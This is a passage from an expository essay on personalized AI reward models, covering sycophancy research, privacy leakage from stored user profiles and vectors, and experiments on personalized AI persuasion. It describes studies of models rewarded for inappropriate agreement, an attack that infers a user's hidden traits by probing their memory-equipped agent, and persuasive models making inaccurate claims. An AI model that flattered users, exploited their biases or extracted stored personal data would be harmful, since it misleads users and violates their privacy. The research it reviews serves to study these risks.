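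These were pooled models, but a personalized model that weights shared base functions inherits the faults of those functions. If the function labeled "affirmation" also responds to jargon, B's weight of 1.4 applies to both affirmation and jargon.

### Three readings of user B

Suppose that none of these problems occurred and the model estimated B's weights exactly, at 0.3 on depth and 1.4 on affirmation. We still wouldn't know how much of the 1.4 B endorses. On reflection, B may endorse all of it, or only 0.2, with the other 1.2 coming from a weakness for praise. B may even dislike praise on reflection but give in to it anyway. The table shows these cases for the original pair of answers, where answer 1 has more depth and answer 2 is more affirming.

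| Endorsed weight on affirmation | Weight from bias | Chance that B picks answer 1 | Chance if B acted only on endorsed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| −1.4 | 2.8 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

With an endorsed weight of 0.2, B's endorsed rewards are nearly equal, at 0.29 for answer 1 and 0.28 for answer 2. Based on these rewards alone, B would choose each answer about half the time, but the bias raises the probability of choosing answer 2 to 70 percent.

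More comparisons, however varied, cannot separate the endorsed part of the 1.4 from the bias, because every choice depends only on the sum of the two.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. Any behavior is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce that behavior whatever the reward. An observer who sees only the behavior and assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any theory of what the person wants. A system that acts on its best guess could incur at least half the worst possible loss.

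The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function together, and this remedy fails as well. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do.
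- The person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of what they do.

A short program can construct each of these from the behavior itself. A realistic explanation needs more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It is therefore probably longer, though the researchers argue for this step and do not prove it. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a realistic explanation from its mirror image, in which the reward and the planner are both reversed, since reversing both takes hardly any extra code. (The result assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short.)

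The explanation that B is perfectly rational corresponds to the first row of the table, where B endorses the whole 1.4. Ordinary reward models assume something close to this. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for random errors but not systematic ones, so models that use it treat any consistent tendency to choose praise as something the person wants.

To get further, an observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about wants or rationality that cannot be inferred from behavior alone. People must share some of these, since they often agree on who is being irrational. A researcher could explain the effect of the praise to B, show B the same answers with and without it, and ask which kind B wants from now on. If B gives up the praise, that supports the interpretation that B has a large bias, but only if B's informed answer is assumed to count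 for more than B's earlier choices. Informed answers can be unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions affects how people assess their own values.

Another approach is to change what happens to the person and watch the response. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose two options succeed 40 and 60 percent of the time, and a biased user mistakes half of all failures for successes. This user perceives success rates of 70 and 80 percent, and so behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed that often. The researchers proved that an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart, however long the record is.

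An observer who can make an option fail on purpose has a better chance of detecting bias, at least confirmation bias, in which users discount failures more heavily the surer they already are. After enough forced failures, an unbiased user abandons the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types almost completely. But the test can't detect users who overlook a fixed share of successes, because they see the forced failures correctly. It is still unknown whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

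Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 consecutive failures would be far too disruptive for real users, and they want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. Running such a test would mean manipulating people to find out whether they are easy to mislead.

We cannot tell from B's choices whether the taste for praise is a value or a weakness. A developer who treats it as a bias and subtracts 1.2 from B's weight to correct for it may be removing encouragement that B depends on. Someone trying to protect B therefore needs to know which of the three readings is true. Someone who only wants B's approval can ignore the question, because all three predict the same choices and the 1.4 is equally useful under each.

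### How much agreement people reward

Most people would accept the normative assumption that nobody, on reflection, wants an assistant to endorse a false claim. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a similar standard to look for the sources of sycophancy. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. A language model assigned each claim a label such as valid, invalid or contested, and scored each answer from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority on 92 percent of 299 test items.

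They first asked whether people prefer the more agreeable answer, using three sets of human comparisons.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Among the remaining comparisons, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third.

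Some of this lean is reasonable, because many of the claims were true. In HH-RLHF the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. In Community Alignment the gaps were 4.1 and −2.3, so annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers to the invalid claims. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, because the gap was larger for the invalid moral or interpersonal claims (23.4) than for the valid factual ones (14.2). However, when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the gap was −3.5. Inappropriate agreement was higher in preferred answers than in rejected ones by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

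This is weak evidence that people reward flattery in general, but that doesn't make the data safe to train on. If most claims in a dataset are true, raters will usually have good reasons to prefer responses that agree with them, and a model can learn to favor agreement without learning those reasons.

All these figures are averages over many people. A gap of 8.6 points could mean that everyone slightly prefers agreement or that a few people strongly prefer it, and a personalized model is supposed to find those few. Movva and colleagues estimated how much the effect of each feature varied between annotators in Community Alignment. The feature that varied most, by far, was a formatting choice, the use of paragraphs instead of bullet lists, which most annotators disliked and an estimated 18 percent preferred.

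Cheng and colleagues tested whether demographics, personality, attitudes to AI or experience with it changed the effect of flattery. None did, and they concluded that anyone can be susceptible. But each participant saw only one kind of response, so the experiments could not measure any individual's susceptibility and would have missed differences unrelated to the measured traits. If flattery does work about equally well on everyone, an exploiter needs only a pooled model and gains little from B's personal weight.

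A model can also learn to agree with users without any human preferring agreement. In their second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined automated judges, which score answers during training against a written rubric. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, because these seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

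The researchers trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps under each rubric. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent under rubrics that emphasized the chosen values, 36.9 percent under rubrics that emphasized their opposites, and 37.9 percent under a neutral rubric. The gap between the first two grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 2.95 by the end, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 points. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions, so the study shows that a rubric can cause this problem but doesn't show how often rubrics do. The risk seems relevant to any personalized system that turns a user's profile into scoring criteria. For example, a note that B values support could become a criterion that rewards agreeing with B, whatever B meant by support.

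The third study gave the user's profile to the assistant itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages, each written for a particular synthetic persona and designed to draw unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that persona directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, from about 22 to 29 percent. A profile of someone else made little difference, so profile-like text alone does not explain the effect. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

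The effect was weaker when a long run of unrelated science, mathematics and coding questions separated the profile from the message, with the rate 2.4 points above the baseline. Past conversations without any profile also raised the rate, by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they belonged to a different persona. Whether the stakes were medium or high made no overall difference.

The models agreed with these personas more when they had the right description of them, even though nobody had measured what would persuade the personas. A profile can therefore increase flattery without containing any estimates of susceptibility. The researchers say the increase is probably larger than it would be in real deployments, because synthetic personas express their preferences more clearly and uniformly than people do and the messages were tailored to them. The study also had no human readers, so it measures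 what assistants write and not how it affects people.

### Liking an answer and being moved by it

A critic can accept almost all of this and still reject the conclusion, because people can like an answer without being influenced by it. B loves praise, for instance, but accepts hardly any more courses because of it, and people's ratings of the activity-monitor reminders did not predict which reminders worked. On this view, even if 1.2 of B's 1.4 is bias, that bias affects only how B grades answers, not what B believes or does.

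In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering responses that people rated more highly also changed their judgment. Participants who had discussed their own conflict with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one, and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends. For imagined conflicts, the differences were 2.04 and 1.45. The version published in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports the same harm. But these are differences between groups, so they don't establish that the people who liked the flattery most were the ones whose judgment it changed most. A sample made up of people like A and B could produce the same averages.

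A better reply is that a system can pursue approval itself, so the outcome used to measure susceptibility can be whether the user picks the answer. If two answers are equally deep but one is a point higher in affirmation, B picks the more affirming one 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they were equally affirming. B's susceptibility to affirmation on this outcome is therefore 0.30, while A's is only 0.05. When the outcome is accepting a course, A is more susceptible than B.

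B is the easier target for a developer who trains an assistant on ratings or to keep people coming back. The developer can use B's weight of 1.4 directly, and B can end up worse off without being persuaded of anything. Even if B really endorses only 0.2 of that weight, a system that maximizes approval will still choose answer 2, which has a depth of 0.4, over an available answer with a depth of 0.9.

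## What can be read from a stored user model

The developer who fitted B's reward model already has B's choices and has little reason to study the stored weights. An employee, a data broker or a thief might have only the stored object, and what they could learn from it depends on its form. They could read a text profile directly, but they would have to decode a user vector.

Information about users can also leak when outsiders have no direct access to the store. In *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) distinguish several kinds of leakage. For example, a user's calendar might contain a medical appointment. If an assistant retrieves the appointment for a task that doesn't need it, or sends it to an outside tool, the leak is from storage. If the system infers from the appointment that the user has a particular illness they never disclosed, the leak is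 from inference. If its recommendations then change, an onlooker may learn of the illness from the system's behavior. They also describe compositional leakage, in which details that reveal little separately reveal a lot together.

### Text profiles

A text profile condenses a long history into a paragraph. For one of the methods that Kirk and colleagues tested, GPT-4o wrote each participant's profile from their demographics, their own account of their preferences, their conversations and their ratings. Anyone who obtains such a profile may learn the person's demographics as well as their preferences. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that a language model given users' full personal context identified their attributes with 100 percent accuracy, as one would expect. Even a query sent without the profile revealed something about the user.

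Text profiles are also becoming better predictors. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual trade-off between vectors, which are good for ranking products but hard to interpret, and text, which is easy to read but hard to train. In the paper's method, a language model writes several profiles of the same shopper and is rewarded for those that best predict the next purchase. The improved profiles are still plain text, so they are no harder for an outsider to read.

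Deleting the name from a profile does not make it anonymous. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to describe how a person behaves in conversation with an assistant, so that users could be simulated realistically. For example, a description might be that the person adds requirements one at a time instead of stating them all at the start. For 147 people with two conversations each, the researchers then asked GPT-5.4 mini to pick out a person's second conversation from four candidates.

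GPT-5.4 mini picked correctly from four candidates 44 percent of the time when it read the full conversations and 51 percent when it read only the learned descriptions. The difference is ten people, so the descriptions may not be better than the conversations, but both results are well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Mehri and colleagues warn that such descriptions could help someone link conversations by the same user. They did not test finding one person among millions, which would be much harder than choosing from four.

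### Decoding a vector

A thief who has only B's two weights, 0.3 and 1.4, learns almost nothing. If the thief also has the shared reward functions, they can score any message as B would and pick the wording B likes best, without knowing what either weight represents. Working out what the weights represent is useful for other purposes, such as learning about B's life or searching a million vectors for people of a certain kind.

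In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a method they developed at Amazon for interpreting user embeddings, the vectors that a recommender system computes from what people buy or watch. They assume that each person's behavior mixes a few common patterns. Suppose 70 percent of a shopper's purchases fit the pattern "dog lover" and 30 percent fit "new parent". If the embedding is the average of the vectors for the products bought, it will be roughly 0.7 times the typical dog-lover vector plus 0.3 times the typical new-parent vector. For embeddings from more complex networks, this holds only approximately.

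The task is then to recover the patterns and the proportions from the embeddings alone. Kozaczuk and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find features in answers. Its encoder turns an embedding into a longer list of activations, most of them zero and none negative. Its decoder rebuilds the embedding by adding up one direction per activation, each multiplied by its size. Training minimizes

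‖û − u‖² + λ(ŵ₁ + ŵ₂ + …)

where u is the embedding, û is the rebuilt version, ŵ₁, ŵ₂ and so on are the activations, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes them. The penalty favors explanations that use few directions. With the shopping data, the network had 512 directions for embeddings of 128 numbers, and about 23 were active for a typical user.

To name each direction, the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the purchase records of ten people with high activations on it and ten with none, and asked what set the first group apart. The model returned a label such as "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers", a description and a confidence score. To search, someone types a description of the people they want. A second language model rates each named direction from 0 to 10 for relevance to that description. The system keeps the directions that score at least 5 and ranks users by their weighted activations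 on them.

To check the decoding step against known answers, the researchers had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 invented shoppers, each a mix of two to six out of 75 patterns. They trained a recommender on these histories and decoded its embeddings with an autoencoder, which found directions that closely matched 73 of the 75 patterns. It was less successful at recovering each shopper's mix: the recovered proportions had an average similarity of 0.58 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, while a linear readout fitted with the true answers reached 0.78. Such a decoder may therefore describe the patterns in a population better than it describes any one person.

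The true patterns are unknown in real data, so the test was whether plain-language searches found the right people. The table shows the AUC and the lift, which is how many times more common the right people were at the top of the ranking than in the whole population.

| Data | Target of the search | AUC | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon purchases, 5,027 people | Later buyers in a category, such as pet supplies | 0.71 | 1.93 |
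| Amazon purchases | People who reported a new baby or a house move | 0.72 | 5.30 |
| Film ratings, 6,040 people | Fans of a kind of film | 0.69 | 2.53 |
| Film ratings | Age, gender and occupation groups | 0.58 | 2.00 |

Life events stand out, with a lift of 5.30 averaged over two searches, one for movers and one for new parents. More than a fifth of the shoppers had moved, so the lift for movers could not have exceeded 4.7. The lift for new parents must therefore have been at least 5.9, which means that at least 30 percent of the top-ranked people were new parents, compared with 5 percent of all shoppers. However, these events were among the easiest to find. The researchers left out others, such as divorces and job changes, because too few people reported them or because they didn't show up in what people bought.

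Demographic groups were much harder to find. An AUC of 0.58 is only slightly better than chance, so the method's guesses about a particular viewer's gender or occupation would often be wrong. But the method used no examples of people whose traits were known, and an attacker who has such examples can train a classifier on them instead. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, review earlier studies in which recommender embeddings leaked private attributes. They also cite a study that inferred users' gender from the ratings themselves, with the help of a small group who had disclosed theirs.

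Their own experiments used embeddings of film and book descriptions. With only a list of 1,000 film titles and the same embedding model, they could usually identify the film an embedding represented. For one popular embedding model, the correct title had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.91, where 1 means it always ranked first. So embeddings may be easy to match against public data even though people can't read them.

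Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that plain-language search makes it easier to infer sensitive traits, such as recent life events, and that anyone who holds the embeddings and the example users' histories can do it. But they also note that once the directions have names, a company can look for the sensitive ones and remove them, which it can't do with an undecoded vector.

Like the bereavement in a text profile, a decoded life event tells an exploiter more about a person's vulnerability than about their susceptibility.

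### From shopping to reward models

These were embeddings of shopping and viewing habits, so it is an inference that the same method would work on a reward model's user vectors. Many personalized reward models also describe each user as a weighted sum of shared directions, but the theory behind the decoding assumes positive weights and a record of what people chose to do. Reward weights can be negative, and they come from choices between two texts that someone else supplied. Kozaczuk and colleagues list explicit negative feedback among the cases they have not tested.

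As of December 2026, no published study appears to have decoded sensitive traits from the user vectors of a personalized reward model. However, *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained simple classifiers called probes to detect a user's age, gender, race and socioeconomic status from the internal activations of chat models. Researchers could train similar probes without much difficulty on user vectors fitted to PRISM, which includes participants' demographics.

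Eldagla and colleagues came closest to a direct test, but they tried to interpret individual users' directions only for artificial users, whose true preferences they knew. An artificial user's own direction predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points better than a random other user's direction did. For real users in PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. Someone who stole a real user's fitted direction would therefore have predicted that user's choices about as well with a random other user's direction.

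A model may reveal a user's past choices even if it predicts new ones badly. In the same study, LoRe correctly predicted 99.5 percent of the choices in its training data but only 61 percent of new ones, so it had largely memorized the training data. Eldagla and colleagues did not examine whether an outsider could extract a particular user's past choices from such a model.

### When there is little to read

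Some user vectors contain no information about the user. Kim and Kim found this problem, called posterior collapse, in variational preference learning, where the decoder receives the full prompt and answer as well as the vector, and so can predict most choices without the vector. If the comparisons are few or noisy, the encoder can reduce the loss most easily by giving every user the same standard normal distribution, which brings the penalty on the vectors to zero.

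Kim and Kim detected collapse by creating an opposite for each user who had made every choice the other way. The vector's average changes sign for the opposite user in a working model but stays the same in a collapsed one. They also counted active units, the numbers in the vector whose averages vary noticeably between users. On data with four types of simulated users, who cared about helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness, the original method had no active units at any of three penalty strengths with either of two language models. It predicted about 57 percent of choices correctly, the same as a pooled model.

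Their remedy trains the encoder to produce opposite vectors for opposite users. With this training, 77 to 96 percent of the units were active and accuracy rose to about 62 percent. The change that made personalization work also made it easier to infer a user's type from the vector, because the vectors formed clearer clusters by type even though the encoder never received the types.

Active units do not always improve accuracy. On easier data with two user types, the original method had 88 percent active units in one setting but was only 0.1 points more accurate than the pooled model. Because the encoder reads the text of each comparison, its vectors might reflect the subjects people ask about instead of their tastes. Kim and Kim did not test for this.

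Short vectors also limit what a thief can learn. B's vector has only two numbers, so it can't separately track age, income, health and politics. It can still be a clue to one of these if that trait correlates with a taste for affirmation.

The weights have no fixed meaning either. If the developer replaces the two shared functions with their sum (depth plus affirmation) and their difference (depth minus affirmation), B's weights become 0.85 and −0.55, and every reward stays the same. To interpret the weights, a thief needs the shared functions and some outside labels, such as texts known to be flattering or users whose traits are known. These labels can also mislead. Eldagla and colleagues compared directions in their model with directions for named concepts, which they built from contrasting texts written by a language model. Using a different language model to write the texts changed the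 results by more than the size of the effects they were trying to measure. Some developers deliberately give each weight a readable meaning, which would save a thief from having to work it out.

### Inferring what nobody stored

Raw conversations are easier to exploit than vectors because the attacker doesn't have to train anything. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) formalizes an attack in which someone puts a person's writing into a prompt and asks an existing language model for attributes such as age, location or gender.

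Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish what a system remembers from what it infers. If Alice asks ChatGPT to help with an email requesting sick leave, it can store the request as a fact. It could also infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and the state of her health. The researchers ran the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users through a system that extracted facts and drew inferences from them. Each participant rated about twelve inferences. Participants picked half of these themselves, and the system chose the rest for their sensitivity.

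Participants rated 77 percent of the 215 inferences as accurate. One inference was that a participant might be socially isolated, which she had not expected the system to infer. Another drew on legal records related to a participant's gender identity. The system also made mistakes, such as treating a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the user and treating a single request as a habit.

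The 77 percent figure may overstate the system's accuracy. Many people would agree that they sometimes feel pressure at work, and the researchers did not test how many inferences about somebody else participants would also accept. Even so, the specific examples show that ordinary chats can contain enough to infer health problems, loneliness or gender identity, which could help someone choose whom to exploit. If the system saves such an inference in a text profile, anyone who opens the profile can read it.

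Salha-Galvan and Xu point out that inference is not a privacy violation in itself, since personalization depends on it. They object when a system infers more than its task needs or the user would expect, especially if it keeps the result or uses it elsewhere.

### What an assistant's behavior reveals

An outsider may not need access to the chats or the profile. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied assistants that deal with other people on a user's behalf. The attacker is one of those people, such as a colleague or a service provider. The attacker can only make ordinary requests and see the replies, and is not allowed to ask what the assistant has stored.

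Suppose the attacker asks for a restaurant suggestion without mentioning diet, and the assistant proposes vegetarian places. The user may be vegetarian, or the choice may be a coincidence. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the pattern holds, then asks the assistant to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet, because a vegetarian order would prove nothing if the attacker had asked for one. The attacker accepts the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian if the assistant orders vegetarian food again, and drops it if the order is mostly meat. Each new request tests hypotheses that are still open.

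Li and colleagues tried this on three open memory systems with up to 16 follow-up requests. The method scored an F1 of 0.62 on the attacker's claims about the user, compared with 0.10 for the best earlier attack. On a smaller set of cases, the score was 0.65 when each request was chosen based on earlier replies, 0.28 with a fixed list of about as many requests, and 0.003 with the first reply alone. The attacker learned almost everything by comparing replies, which makes this a clear case of compositional leakage.

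The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, scoring 0.50 after at most three requests, compared with 0.18 for the best alternative. The users were synthetic, and each service had only 20 test cases. Each case concerned a fact that the researchers had confirmed the service had kept, so the score does not measure how often these services retain something worth finding.

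Most systems of this kind condense a user's history before using it. Many people regard this as a privacy benefit, and it does make the original wording harder to extract. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, summarizing the key facts cut exact recovery of planted secrets by 64 to 76 percent. But if a summary guides the assistant's choices, an attacker can still infer information in it from those choices. The attacker then recovers the assistant's model of the user, including any mistakes in it.

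## How much personal information adds to persuasion

Someone who learns that a user is vegetarian, lonely or fond of encouragement still has to use that knowledge to influence them. Researchers have measured how much it helps by trying to persuade people in the same way with and without it. In the largest experiment, the information added very little. Several smaller studies found larger effects, partly because they compared different things.

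### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, and rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no such conversation.

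The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's initial rating and written explanation in the model's prompt. Another was to fine-tune models on conversations, about half of which came with that information and nine other facts about the participant, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

The third was a personalized reward model trained on changes of belief instead of approval. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive it would be. With a new participant, the system wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, scored them all and sent the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N sampling, with persuasion as the reward. To personalize the reward model, they included the participant's initial view, reasons and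 nine facts in about half of the training conversations. During the experiment, they randomized whether the reward model received this information, so any difference between the two groups shows how much the personal data helped a system trained to use them.

Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any study. Other changes to the system usually added more.

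| Change | Added persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personalization, all methods | 0.43 |
| Reward model for persuasion, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Reward model for persuasion, open models | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with August 2024 | 3.50 |

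The reward model's advantage over personalization was large only for the open models. With commercial models, the reward model added 0.63 points, not much more than personal information did. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial models write candidates too similar for selection to help much. The same problem would limit a personalized reward model, because knowing the listener doesn't help if all 20 candidates make the same argument. The candidates also came from a single prompt each time, and choosing across prompts might have worked better. Better methods might therefore gain more than 0.43 points from personal data.

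A persuader can evidently mislead many people without knowing much about any of them. The most effective prompt was an instruction to give plenty of facts and evidence. Under that prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62 percent of them were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. Instructing the model to fit its case to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply instructing it to be as persuasive as possible. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved people by 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate.

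The baseline in this experiment was also hard to beat, because even without personal data, a model in conversation reads what the participant writes and can respond to their objections. The experiment measured how much personal data added to the persuasive effect of such a conversation.

### Why other studies found more

How much personalization appears to add depends heavily on what the personalized message is compared with. The seller in the earlier example, who recommends courses to A and B, could match the wording to each user or do something simpler.

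| Wording | A accepts | B accepts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched: praise for A, "most people take this one" for B | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.435 |
| "Most people take this one" for both | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.380 |
| Mismatched: "most people take this one" for A, praise for B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.315 |
| Neutral for both | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.300 |

Without profiles, a seller's sensible choice is the line that works best overall. Matching the wording to each person beats that line by only 5.5 points. Matched wording beats mismatched wording by 12 points, but a seller without profiles would not deliberately give people mismatched wording.

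*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) draws most of its evidence from comparisons between messages written for different kinds of people. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, the researchers had OpenAI's models write ads and political appeals tailored to particular traits. In one sub-study, participants saw an iPhone ad written for extraverts next to one written for introverts and indicated which was more persuasive. The more extraverted they were, the more they favored the ad for extraverts. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of such an effect comes from matched messages persuading more and how much from mismatched messages persuading less.

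Their final study did include generic ads. The researchers recruited 297 people whose personalities they had measured months earlier, picked each person's most extreme trait, and had ChatGPT write ads to suit it. Participants were willing to pay an average of $58 more for a weekend in Rome after seeing the personalized ad than after seeing the generic one. The difference for a pair of Nike sneakers was about $2, which could be chance (p = 0.09).

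These studies also did not measure changes of opinion. Participants rated how persuasive a message was or named a price, and nobody bought anything. In a preregistered test where each person saw only one message per topic, Matz and colleagues found that matched messages got higher ratings but had no significant effect on what people said they would pay or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* also used persuasiveness ratings, for political ads that had run on Facebook. Such ratings may not reliably indicate susceptibility, as the activity-monitor reminders suggested.

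*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how debates changed people's opinions. In the study, 900 people in the US debated a social or political question with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher than when the opponent was human.

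The 81 percent figure combines the effect of the personal facts with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Without the facts, GPT-4's estimated advantage over humans was 22 percent, which could be due to chance. Together, the two figures imply that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 percent. That is still a large effect, but it comes from about 150 debates of each kind and barely reached significance (p = 0.04). Small studies with such results tend to overestimate effects. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who did not.

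More detailed personal data can't explain why these studies found larger effects. Matz and colleagues used a single trait, and Salvi and colleagues used six demographic facts. Hackenburg and colleagues had each participant's opinion and reasons as well as nine facts, yet found the smallest effect.

A more plausible explanation is that personal data help most when the system has few other ways to learn about the person. A system that writes an ad gets no reply to learn from. In the debates, participants defended a randomly assigned side, so their arguments revealed little about what they believed, and GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. Personal data may therefore have helped it choose which argument to make. Salvi and colleagues found no real difference in writing style between personalized and ordinary debates, and suspect that the personalized ones raised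 different issues. In the UK conversations, by contrast, participants explained their own views and the model had room for many arguments. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by varying how much a system can learn from the conversation itself.

### Experiments from 2026

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) provides the strongest new evidence for a large effect. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks with comparable prospects, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. In some conversations it adapted its manner to the participant's personality, and in some it framed its arguments around the participant's demographics and values without changing the recommendation or the evidence.

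Adapting the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 percent. It also doubled the odds of a larger move toward the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). Participants noticed when the manner was adapted, but this had no reliable effect on their rankings. A record of how someone likes to be spoken to may therefore be of little use for changing their decisions, even when facts about their circumstances and values are useful.

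People who heard tailored arguments felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable, or rate its answers as better. Training a reward model on these ratings would therefore have given it no signal to favor the tailored arguments, while training it on people's decisions would have.

The stock task probably made people easier to persuade. The three options were about equally good, so a slight push could change how people ranked them, while people hold many political opinions more firmly. Rahman and colleagues also kept the sequence of arguments the same, which may have left the unpersonalized AI less free to adapt to what people told it.

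Other recent results are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals brought in larger donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other, while falsely personalized appeals did consistently worse than both. This fits the example of A and B, where much of the gap between matched and mismatched wording came from the harm done by a bad match. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation in a fictional scenario. The 407 participants tended to side with the assistant even when it used no personal information. The cues that changed how persuaded people were had no detectable effect on how much they relied on the assistant.

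*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is a small study that used bodily reactions as personal data. Its 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with a chatbot about opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the participant's heart rate and pupil size. Participants moved toward its position in 53 percent of those conversations and in 26 percent of the others. However, the prompt for the conversations with measurements also told the chatbot to infer the participant's state and choose a suitable tone. As a result, the chatbot asked fewer questions, and this more assertive style could explain some or all of the difference.

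No pooled estimate establishes how much personal information adds to persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists personalization as a gap in the research because most studies gave everyone the same kind of message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings on personalization conflicting and notes that most work on AI persuasion concerns public policy and uses American or British participants. The best-supported conclusion is that a few personal facts add little to a well-informed political argument, but may add considerably more when someone is choosing between options they like about equally.

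### Five days of advice

A personalized assistant might influence people without trying to persuade them, for example by gaining their trust over repeated conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot kept no information between sessions. For the memory group, it received summaries of earlier conversations. For the survey group, it received a description of the participant that Google's Gemini had written from a long questionnaire about personality, life events and habits.

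The table compares each personalized group with the group without personalization, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
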